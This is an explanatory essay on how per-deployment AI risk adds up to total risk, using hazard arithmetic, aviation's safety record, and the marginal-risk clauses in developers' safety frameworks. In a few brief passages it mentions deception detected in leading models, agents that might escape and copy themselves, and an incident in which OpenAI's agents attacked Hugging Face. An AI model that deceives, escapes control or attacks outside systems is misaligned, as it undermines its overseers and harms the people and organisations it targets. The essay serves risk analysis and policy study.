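# Can reducing the risk of each AI deployment keep total AI risk acceptable?

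## How risk per deployment adds up to total risk

AI developers work on safety mostly one model at a time. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor it when it works unattended, and test it before release. Each measure lowers the chance that a given model, conversation or hour of work ends in serious harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, a biological weapon built with a model's help, or an AI system that escapes human control. The chance of such harm over the next year or decade also depends on how much AI the world uses.

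If a company introduces a safeguard that halves its model's failure rate, but people then use the model four times as much, the company should expect twice as many failures.

*Deployment* means putting an AI model to use, inside or outside the company that made it. *Per-deployment risk* is the chance of a specified serious harm per unit of deployment, such as a conversation or a run of an AI agent (a model that carries out a multi-step task with little supervision). *Exposure* is the number of those units in a given period. *Total risk* is the chance of that harm from all deployments by all developers over a stated period.

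Companies make decisions about the risk of each deployment, but it is much less clear that anyone makes decisions about total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers' safety frameworks tend to accept or reject individual risks and often lack an explicit rule for judging the sum of the company's risks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI, 2025) points to a wider gap, noting that scholars mostly discuss risk management one company at a time, while society accepts the combined risk from all of them.

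### From one use to many

Call the per-deployment risk p and the exposure N. One use passes without harm with probability 1 − p. If the uses are independent, all N of them pass without harm with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one harm is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

For small p, (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−Np). If Np is also small, the probability of at least one harm, 1 − (1 − p)^N, is roughly Np. With p at one in a million, 100,000 uses give an Np of 0.1 and a true probability of about 9.5 percent. A million uses give an Np of 1 and a probability of about 63 percent, so Np is no longer a good estimate of the probability. Np is still the expected number of harms, however large it gets. If the company with the new safeguard began at one in a million and 100,000 uses, its probability of at least one harm has risen from 9.5 percent to about 18 percent.

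Real uses don't all carry the same p. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query its own probability p_i of drawing out a bad response. They define *aggregate risk* as 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), which is the same formula with a separate probability for each query. They estimated these probabilities rather than relying on a single answer to each query, since a prompt that the model refuses nearly every time can still occasionally produce usable instructions. They found many queries with a small but non-zero chance of this. A few of the worst queries often account for much of the risk.

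This makes p easy to underestimate. If a model fails half the time on one query in a million and never on the rest, its average p is one in two million. A test of a thousand queries would contain none of the bad queries 99.9 percent of the time, while a service that handles a billion queries a day would produce about 500 failures daily. These scales are realistic, since Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and actual use at billions a day.

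The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If failures share a cause, such as a flaw in a widely used model, the chance of at least one harm differs from what the formula gives, though the expected number of harms is still Np.

A risk figure means very little without a unit. At a billion queries a day, even a one-in-a-trillion risk of harm per query comes to 0.365 expected harms a year, or about a 31 percent chance of at least one. The unit also has to fit the harm. An agent that breaks into a company's network takes many actions to do it, so it makes more sense to measure how often such runs go wrong than to divide the risk among thousands of individual model outputs.

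Older industries have the same issue. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A fleet that flew ten million hours a year at exactly that rate would average one such failure a century. If it flew a hundred times as much, it would average one a year, even though every aircraft still met the standard.

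Severity can also grow. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) write the expected harm from each route to misuse as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm done by a success. AI can increase any of the three. An attack with several stages succeeds only if every stage does, so they multiply the chances of the stages, and modest gains in ability compound. Raising an attacker's chance at each of five stages from 50 to 60 percent raises the overall chance of success from about 3 percent to nearly 8 percent.

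The exposure term also depends on how a developer releases the model. Public access over the internet counts as 1, and restricted access counts as less than 1. Open weights can count as more than 1, because anyone can download the model, copy it and remove its safeguards.

For harms made up of many separate incidents, like fraud or data theft, expected harm is the natural measure of total risk. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of about $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage without AI (range $100 billion to $1 trillion), and they describe their other settings as illustrative. From that baseline, each 1 percent increase in attacks adds about $5 billion a year, if the added attacks succeed as often and cost as much as the rest. For irreversible harms, the chance of at least one event matters more than the expected harm.

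### Risk over time

A single N works for a fixed period, but over longer periods both p and N change, so a *hazard rate* is easier to use. This is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the *cumulative hazard*, H, and the probability of catastrophe by the end is 1 − e^(−H). This is the earlier formula applied to many short intervals instead of many uses.

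*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month, which over a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, or a probability of about 11 percent. The cumulative hazard and the probability are close here, but the gap widens as the hazard grows. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. A hazard rate can also exceed 1. In the scenario Gan models, it reaches 1.20 a month at the end of a full-speed race to very advanced AI. If it held steady at that level, the chance of catastrophe within one month would be about 70 percent.

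Hazards from different developers add up, at least as long as no developer's hazard affects another's. If three companies each create a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, everyone faces a total hazard of 0.3 percent a year. Hazards also add up over future years, but past years don't count toward the total, because a year that passes safely leaves no danger behind, unlike carbon emissions, which stay in the air.

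A state risk grows with the time spent in a vulnerable state, while a step risk comes from making a particular transition. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, credits this distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The standard example of a state risk is an asteroid strike, which becomes likelier the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect asteroids. The usual example of a step risk is the creation of the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Taking twice as long over that transition does not generally double the risk.

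If all AI danger were of that second kind, the number of conversations would hardly matter. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes roughly this view, treating superintelligence as a spike in risk. After the spike, total existential risk probably stops rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the new system can prevent all the others. Gan instead finds both kinds of danger within AI development. *State hazard* is the danger of having models of a given capability in use, and it accrues each month they remain in use. *Step hazard* is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it accrues per unit of capability gained, however long the advance takes. State hazard can be counted per conversation, agent run or company-month, while the natural unit for step hazard is the release or the training run behind it.

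With the hazard split this way, slowing down can increase total risk. Suppose that models in use carry a state hazard of 0.1 percent a month, each new generation adds a step hazard of 1 percent, and ten generations lie ahead. At six months per generation, the cumulative hazard is 0.06 from the state and 0.10 from the steps, or 0.16 in all. At twelve months per generation, the state contributes 0.12 and the steps still contribute 0.10, so the total rises to 0.22. This calculation leaves out what developers might learn about safety in the extra months, which is the main reason anyone proposes to slow down. In Gan's model, that knowledge scales down both kinds of hazard for every later model.

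### When growth outruns protection

The yearly hazard from deployment is exposure times per-deployment risk. If the specified harm only sometimes leads to the feared catastrophe, as with a successful break-in that may not spread, the hazard is also multiplied by a severity factor, the share of such harms that become catastrophes. The hazard rises if exposure times severity grows faster than per-deployment risk falls. If per-deployment risk falls faster, the hazard shrinks, and the cumulative hazard over all future time can stay finite.

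Suppose the hazard in the first year is 0.1 percent and use grows fourfold a year, with severity fixed. If risk per use falls fivefold a year, each year's hazard is four fifths of the one before, and the hazards over all years, without end, add up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5 percent. If risk per use falls only threefold a year, each year's hazard is a third larger than the last. The table gives the probability of catastrophe by the end of each year, with the break-even case in the middle.

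| Years | Risk per use falls fivefold a year | Fourfold | Threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 61% |
| 30 | 0.5% | 3.0% | over 99.9% |

The right-hand column describes a company or an industry with an excellent safety record by the usual measure. By the tenth year, each use is nearly 20,000 times safer than in the first. But use has grown about 260,000-fold, so the hazard is 13 times higher.

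A clean record over the first five years is also almost no help in telling the paths apart, because the chance that nothing has gone wrong by then is at least 99 percent in every column.

The break-even point depends on how severe failures are. If the share of failures that turn catastrophic grows by half each year, as more capable models do more consequential work, protection has to improve more than sixfold a year to keep up. The fivefold improvement would then let total risk reach about 17 percent after 20 years, instead of holding it at 0.5 percent indefinitely.

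These rates are made up to show the mechanism. Gan says that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard, and the other rates are uncertain too. Hazard also doesn't have to grow in proportion to use. In one version of the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the extinction hazard follows the logarithm of consumption, so it rises by equal amounts while consumption grows exponentially. If the annual hazard starts at 0.1 percent and rises by 0.1 percentage points a year, the probability of extinction is about 5 percent after 10 years and 19 percent after 20. The second decade is much less risky than in the threefold column. The paper also tries a hazard that levels off at some maximum. In both versions, the cumulative hazard still grows without limit, but more slowly.

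Even a falling hazard may not be enough to keep total risk acceptable. The economist Philip Trammell and his co-author Leopold Aschenbrenner state that long-run survival is possible if and only if the cumulative hazard is finite. In an example from their paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the hazard at time t is the product of a technology level that grows as (1 + t)^k and a safety factor that shrinks as (1 + t)^(−2). If k is below 1, the total hazard is finite. If k is above 1, the total is infinite and the probability of surviving forever is zero. With k at 1.5, for example, the hazard falls to a tenth of its starting level after 99 years and keeps falling, but too slowly for the total to be finite. Steady yearly percentage reductions like those in the table avoid this problem, since a hazard that shrinks by a fifth every year always has a finite sum. But the decline has to continue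 every year, so the 0.5 percent holds only if protection keeps outpacing growth for as long as growth lasts.

### What "acceptable" can mean

This arithmetic doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. Other industries often set a fixed probability, like the aviation limit. Koessler and colleagues also cite UK nuclear regulation, which treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Regulators also use standards without a numerical limit, such as requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which depends on whether further protection is feasible at a sensible cost.

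Another approach is to weigh the risk against the benefit. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with heart disease. Each day without surgery carries a small risk of death that adds up over time, while surgery might kill the patient at once or add many years of life. In his simplest model, people live 40 more years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it if they survive its launch. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone, so any x below about 97 percent is low enough. The model deliberately counts only people now alive. Someone who gives weight to future generations would accept far less risk, and so would someone who doubts the 1,400 years.

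"Acceptable" can also mean no worse than before. Anterola and colleagues count only the risk that AI adds to a baseline without AI. They note that OpenAI's framework uses *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, such as the risk other developers' models already pose. *Absolute risk* is the risk without any baseline subtracted.

The three standards can give different answers on the same facts. In the threefold column, the risk stays below a fixed limit of 1 percent a year until the tenth year. Bostrom's cut-off, if stretched to cover a danger spread over two decades, would allow the 61 percent risk. Whether things are "no worse than before" depends on the unit, because each year the risk per use falls to a third of its previous level while the annual risk rises by a third. In practice, the choice of standard rests largely with developers. The *International AI Safety Report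 2026* (2026), an assessment of the evidence on AI risks, finds no established mechanism for validating their decisions to accept a risk before release.

People who accept all of the formulas above still disagree about whether making each deployment safer can keep total risk acceptable, and they fall roughly into four camps. Some think falling risk per use can be enough, because protection can improve faster than use and severity grow. Others would judge each new model against the models already available, because withholding it removes only the risk it adds. A third camp wants a fixed limit on total risk. *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the example of holding each company below a 1 percent existential risk per month. The most pessimistic camp thinks any hazard that never fades eventually ends in catastrophe. Even the 0.1 percent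 annual risk in the break-even column adds up to 3 percent after 30 years and 95 percent after 3,000.

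## The view that falling risk per use can be enough

Researchers who think protection can outpace the growth of AI expect the riskiest uses of AI to spread slowly. They expect much of the protection to come from outside the AI model, and they think society can learn to absorb the failures that get through. Commercial aviation is a precedent for their view, because fatal accidents became rarer over decades as the number of flights kept rising.

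### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean that AI is a technology like electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades while people stayed in control of them. They expect AI to become far more capable but doubt that more capable models quickly lead to more dangerous deployments.

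A new capability has little effect until somebody builds a product around it and organisations change how they work, which takes longest where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Complex models are hard to test for every condition in which they will be used. A sepsis prediction tool made by the company Epic, for example, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied on doctors having already made the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

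On this view, exposure to serious harm depends on the number of consequential uses, which can grow much more slowly than the number of conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The survey is two years old, so it is weak evidence of how fast use is growing now, but it does show a gap between trying a tool and relying on it.

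They also think per-deployment risk can fall without the model becoming any safer. They consider training a model to refuse misuse brittle, because whether a task is harmful depends on its context. An attacker who wants to trick an employee into giving up a password might ask for a summary of public social media profiles and then for a persuasive email, and neither request looks malicious. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training are better defences because they come later in the attack. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to screen people who order the materials. These defences work against attackers using any developer's model, including one with no safeguards, so they reduce total risk directly.

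The last part of the argument concerns the severity of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prioritize *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over *nonproliferation*, which means limiting who can have powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so they expect some people to get around such limits. A society that had relied on the limits would then have few other protections.

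Kapoor and Narayanan narrowed the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They argue that slow adoption supports their forecast about jobs but doesn't protect against misuse, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The risk of misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. Their best example is the fuzzer, a tool that finds bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of inputs. Fuzzers have been better than unaided people at finding bugs for years, and anyone can download one. Yet they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

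They don't claim that this happens smoothly. Early internet worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, and many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. They call the government's record on resilience underwhelming. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risk. This is a serious weakness in the case as a forecast, because the case depends most on the protection that governments have done least to build, while use is growing.

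In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said this framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that produces better AI systems.

### Learning from small failures

AI developers make a version of the incremental argument, which OpenAI calls *iterative deployment*. A company releases a model that can still do only limited damage, watches what goes wrong, and fixes the problems before it releases a stronger one. If it withheld its models until they seemed perfect, it would learn much less about how people misuse them, and the first public failure would involve a far more capable system.

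Learning from failures works better when many small ones come before a large one. Suppose minor failures outnumber catastrophes by 1,000 to 1, and fixing each one removes 2 percent of the remaining risk. Halving the risk then takes about 35 minor failures, and the chance that a catastrophe comes first is about 3 percent. If minor failures outnumber catastrophes by only 10 to 1, that chance is about 96 percent. It would still be about 80 percent if each fix removed 4 percent of the remaining risk. The fixes also have to carry over to the next model, and past failures are least informative about the risk introduced by a new generation of models.

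Self-driving cars are a case where the process has worked fairly well. As Narayanan and Kapoor describe it, better technology let companies drive in more realistic conditions, which gave them better data, which improved the technology again. This took more than two decades, because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. The cautious company, Waymo, came out ahead, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these outcomes. Social media companies, they say, faced much weaker pressure to make their recommendation algorithms safe, because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product.

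The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel gives a more general reason to expect unsafe technologies to improve or disappear, which is that the less safe a technology is, the less reason people have to use it. If the risk of dying in a plane crash outweighed the value of flying, people wouldn't fly. If it doesn't, they fly and are better off on average, even though some of them die, so planes don't make the world worse in either case. An unsafe technology can make the world much worse only if its accidents mostly hurt people who aren't using it, as when a virus escapes from a laboratory.

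So a danger lasts only in the unusual case where users gain a lot and risk little themselves, outsiders bear a large risk, and safety improves slowly. Garfinkel accepts that competition can produce these conditions and that weapons of mass destruction come close to meeting them. In 1968, for example, an American bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Greenland. The United States had kept such bombers in the air for military readiness, while Denmark, which governed Greenland, bore some of the risk and couldn't stop the flights.

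Garfinkel's argument applies well to a chatbot that gives its user bad medical advice, since the person harmed can stop using it. It applies poorly when a model helps someone build a biological weapon, because the attacker gets what he wanted while everyone else bears the risk. Companies that run AI agents fall in between, because they profit from the agents' work but the law determines whether they also pay for the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in meatpacking, steamboats and early aviation, where companies neglected safety while others bore the harm, until regulation made the companies pay for it.

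### The aviation record

By the mid-1990s, flying in the United States was very safe but had stopped getting safer. The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) put the fatal accident rate at 0.3 per million departures. The rate had fallen sharply between 1950 and 1970, then stayed flat for two decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expected more than 800 million passengers in 2007, three times as many as in 1980. The commission cited Boeing's projection that, unless the global accident rate fell, an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost weekly by 2015.

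The commission proposed cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent within ten years. The rate would have to fall by about 15 percent a year, while passenger numbers were forecast to grow by about 4 percent a year. If the target had been met, the forecast had been right, and flights had grown in line with passengers, traffic would have risen by half over the decade and fatal accidents would have fallen by about 70 percent.

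Government agencies, manufacturers, airlines and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997 to pursue the target. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described its methods in AeroSafety World (2007). The team started with the three types of accident that killed the most people: crashes into terrain by planes still under the pilot's control, accidents during approach and landing, and loss of control in flight. For the terrain crashes, analysts took ten well-documented accident reports from several countries, reconstructed the chain of events in each, and listed 106 possible interventions with an estimate of how effective each would be. A second group then assessed which ones were technically possible, affordable and quick enough to matter. The team narrowed these, along with 192 ideas from the study of landing accidents, to 13 safety projects.

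CAST dropped many proposals because they cost a lot and added little safety. By October 2007 it had completed 40 of its 65 projects. It estimated the cost of its risk reduction at $540 million over 13 years, and the savings from fewer accidents at more than $670 million a year. It also began to study incidents that hadn't caused a crash, to find new dangers before they killed anyone.

Estimates of what all this achieved differ. CAST's own figure was a 73 percent reduction in risk by 2007, but it came from a model of how much its projects would have helped in past accidents. Arkansas Online (2007) reported that the actual rate of fatal accidents fell by about 65 percent, from one in nearly 2 million departures to one in about 4.5 million, although those two rates imply a fall of less than 60 percent. The starting rate is also higher than the commission's 0.3 per million, and with so few accidents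 the percentage depends heavily on which years and flights one counts. NHTSA (2016), the US road safety agency, gives an 83 percent fall in fatality risk from 1998 to 2008 and credits new aircraft and regulations as well as CAST. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* gives the same percentage but credits only CAST's measures. The industry came close to its target, but it is uncertain how much of the fall was due to CAST.

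The worldwide trend is similar and matters more for total risk. Western-built commercial jets made 686 million departures between 1959 and 2014, according to Boeing data reported by the Flight Safety Foundation. They made 25.6 million in 2014, about twice the yearly average for that period. Boeing told FlightGlobal (2023) that fatal accidents had declined by nearly 80 percent in 20 years, and Airbus reports on its *Fatal Accidents* page that total accidents continue to fall each decade. Both companies have an interest in a good safety record, but the count in the *Safety Report* (2025) from IATA, the airline association, is also low. The rates in the last column are calculated from IATA's totals.

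| Year | Flights (millions) | Fatal accidents | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 32.0 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 2023 | 38.6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 2024 | 40.6 | 7 | 0.17 |
| Five-year average | 31.8 | 5 | 0.16 |

Five fatal accidents a year is about a tenth of the number Boeing's warning implied, even allowing for differences in which aircraft each source counts. So risk per use can fall fast enough to lower the total for a long time.

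Aviation had less growth to offset, though, because its traffic grew by only a few percent a year. If AI use grew fourfold a year, as in the earlier illustration, a fivefold safety improvement would offset only 14 months of growth, and the commission gave aviation ten years to achieve one. The precedent therefore supports this view most strongly if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that consequential uses of AI spread slowly.

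### Whether AI meets the same conditions

Aviation could learn from its accidents partly because each one did limited damage. Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people, but none of them threatened the industry's ability to investigate the crash and make later flights safer. Most AI failures, such as a wrong answer or a deleted database, also do limited damage. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss two that might not. An agent that controlled almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale, and an agent might escape and copy itself. They see the first mainly as a reason to prevent such concentration of power, and they treat the second as a form of misalignment, where an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user.

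Public investigation was just as important. The *Los Angeles Times* article *NTSB Advises Rudder Changes for Boeing 737s* describes the longest inquiry that the US accident investigation board had ever conducted. The board confirmed that sudden rudder failures had caused two deadly crashes and at least one serious incident over eight years. It also concluded that the fixes the FAA had already required didn't guarantee a safe landing if the rudder failed. Even in the best-run system, learning can be slow and incomplete, which is tolerable when each failure can do only limited harm.

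AI has no investigation system of this quality. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds key limitations in the European duty to report serious incidents and warns that companies may underreport. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) proposes an AI version of aviation's confidential database of near misses, with a shared vocabulary for causes. Nothing about the technology rules out a comparable system, so governments and companies could meet this condition if they chose to.

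The causes of plane crashes were also mostly separate, so CAST could take them one type at a time. A better terrain warning prevents crashes into mountains whatever happens on the runway. AI safeguards, unlike terrain warnings, face attackers who look for ways around them. AI failures can also share a cause when many products run on the same model. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point themselves when arguing against leaving AI to a few companies, and compare it to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Aviation had shared faults too. The 737's rudder problem affected hundreds of aircraft, but they didn't all fail at once.

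Airlines count their flights, so an accident rate has a reliable denominator. AI companies can count the queries they serve, but nobody can count how often people use models they have downloaded. Data on harmful incidents are also poor. Narayanan and Kapoor find a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers actually use AI, and they note that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, which cover a biased selection of incidents.

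Finally, regulators can ground a faulty aircraft design, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes. A company can likewise withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but no one can recall open weights. Aviation is the best precedent for the normal-technology view, yet Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that view, favour open models, which lack this safeguard. They do so because open models spread defensive tools widely and avoid single points of failure, and they accept that the same policy might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

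### Failures that cannot be undone

AI looks most like aviation in its everyday harms. Critics of the incremental view worry about harms that nobody could learn from afterward, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI systems. A developer can halve its failure rate after each mistake and still be too late if the first large mistake can't be undone.

Defenders of this view answer that causing a catastrophe requires getting past several barriers. An attacker with a dangerous model must still obtain materials and equipment and escape detection, and a misaligned system would face many of the same barriers. If three barriers each let through one attempt in ten and fail independently, only one attempt in a thousand gets past all three, but far more will if a single weakness defeats them all.

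Narayanan and Kapoor also expect warnings, because they argue that an organisation won't let an AI system control consequential decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. They give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. Kasirzadeh responds similarly to the objection that today's fixes won't work on superintelligence. Aviation's strict airworthiness rules developed from crude early inspections over decades of failures, and she thinks AI standards could develop in the same way, although she grants that AI poses fundamentally different challenges.

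A system could behave well in small tasks because they are small, then misbehave once it has enough power to succeed. Its good performance at low stakes would then be weak evidence that it is safe at high stakes. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They regard it as an engineering problem and point out that developers can detect it by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems.

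They add that catastrophic misalignment is a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that advanced AI carries a hazard of 1 percent a year and a 90 percent chance that it carries none. The average hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year, but the total probability of catastrophe never exceeds 10 percent. If the hazard were known to be 0.1 percent a year, the total probability would reach 63 percent after 1,000 years. Doubt about whether a danger exists weakens the claim that small risks must add up to near-certain disaster. But the chance of catastrophe in this example still approaches 10 percent, which is far too high by the standards of any industry that sets a numerical limit.

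They compare AI risk to the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the matter. It isn't clear what observation would settle the matter for AI. Detected deceptions and incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 may be the kind of precursor that the incremental view predicts. They are useful only if they lead to fixes that still work on the next model. The rudder investigators had years to find a fault in an aircraft whose design barely changed, while AI developers now replace their leading models within months.

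## The view that each model should be judged against those already available

A company that replaces its leading model every few months has to decide each time whether the new one is safe enough to release. One common view is that the company should ask how much danger the release would add, given the similar models already available. If anyone can download a model that helps with cyberattacks, a company that withholds an equally capable one gives up the benefits of releasing it and may not prevent any attacks.

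Marginal risk is the danger a model adds, and its size depends on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes several baselines a developer can use: what people can do without AI, the models available at some past date, the developer's own previous model, or a competitor's model.

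Suppose the chance of a particular attack was 1 percent a year before modern AI, 2 percent with the models of 2023, 4 percent after a developer's last release and then 5 percent after a competitor's. The developer's next model would raise it to 5.5 percent. That is the absolute risk whichever baseline the developer picks, but the marginal risk is 4.5 percentage points compared with the period before modern AI, 3.5 compared with the 2023 models, 1.5 compared with the developer's last release and 0.5 compared with the competitor's.

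Koessler and colleagues think marginal risk usually makes more sense for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, than for new ones, such as an AI system going rogue. They also want developers to state the increase in risk in absolute terms, because 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more from shark attacks.

### Why compare models at all

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues helped bring the idea into AI policy with a 2024 paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked how much openly released models add to what people could do with existing technology. Other industries make similar comparisons. European transport regulators, for instance, use the principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

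Marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk. Nobody has good data on how often AI will cause a catastrophe, but researchers can test whether people complete more steps of a dangerous procedure with one model than with another. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, make a similar argument about organisations that replace an existing process with an AI system. They often can't find the true error rate of either the process or the system, because outcomes come late or cost too much to check, so it is more practical to estimate the difference between the two. But if the old process wasn't safe enough, an AI system that is no worse will still pass.

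AI companies also argue that one company has limited power over total risk. OpenAI says that if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, this raises the baseline risk and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

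Safeguards also take money and time. Williams and colleagues found no framework that gave this as a reason, but OpenAI has since discussed it more openly. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says OpenAI argues for common standards partly so that companies taking more precautions don't fall behind. It also reports OpenAI's statement that pausing its own training hurt its competitive position.

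### What the company frameworks allow

By October 2025, thirteen AI developers had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table gives the wording they reviewed, except for Anthropic, which has since rewritten its policy.

| Company | Version | How other companies' models count |
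|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | It may justify going ahead partly by the risks that other AI systems already pose |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may adjust its security levels if public models with weaker security are about as capable |
| Meta | February 2025 | It treats a model as critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
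| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Taken literally, Meta's test would not count a model as critical if a second model could make the same attack possible, because the attack could still happen without the first. The same reasoning would apply to the second model, so neither would count as critical.

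OpenAI's clause has the most explicit conditions. OpenAI says it would first rigorously confirm that the situation had changed, publicly acknowledge any adjustment, judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the whole framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the clause may not survive. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra until they meet the company's own safety standards, whatever competitors are offering.

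Anthropic has moved the other way. Its first policy, in 2023, excluded other companies' language models from the baseline to avoid a race to the bottom, except in an extreme emergency. From October 2024, the policy stated that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. The July 2026 version no longer has that clause, and its pledge to pause is weaker than the one in the early policies.

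The new version instead sets conditions for using the argument. If Anthropic judges that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits continuing would bring, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Normally the report needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

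Anthropic also uses comparisons to make its own rules stricter. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match or exceed their protection and to delay its own work until it can. For novel chemical and biological weapons, its fixed baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

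In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI says it prefers honesty about a company's constraints to commitments the company won't keep. But it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### What a company would have to know

According to Williams and colleagues, a company that claims weakening its safeguards would leave total risk unchanged has to establish that a competitor's model has the dangerous capability, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total.

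Companies struggle to tell whether even their own models have dangerous capabilities. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections while still working out whether the model needed them. A competitor's published results can be based on different tests or exaggerate what its model can do. OpenAI has proposed basing common capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

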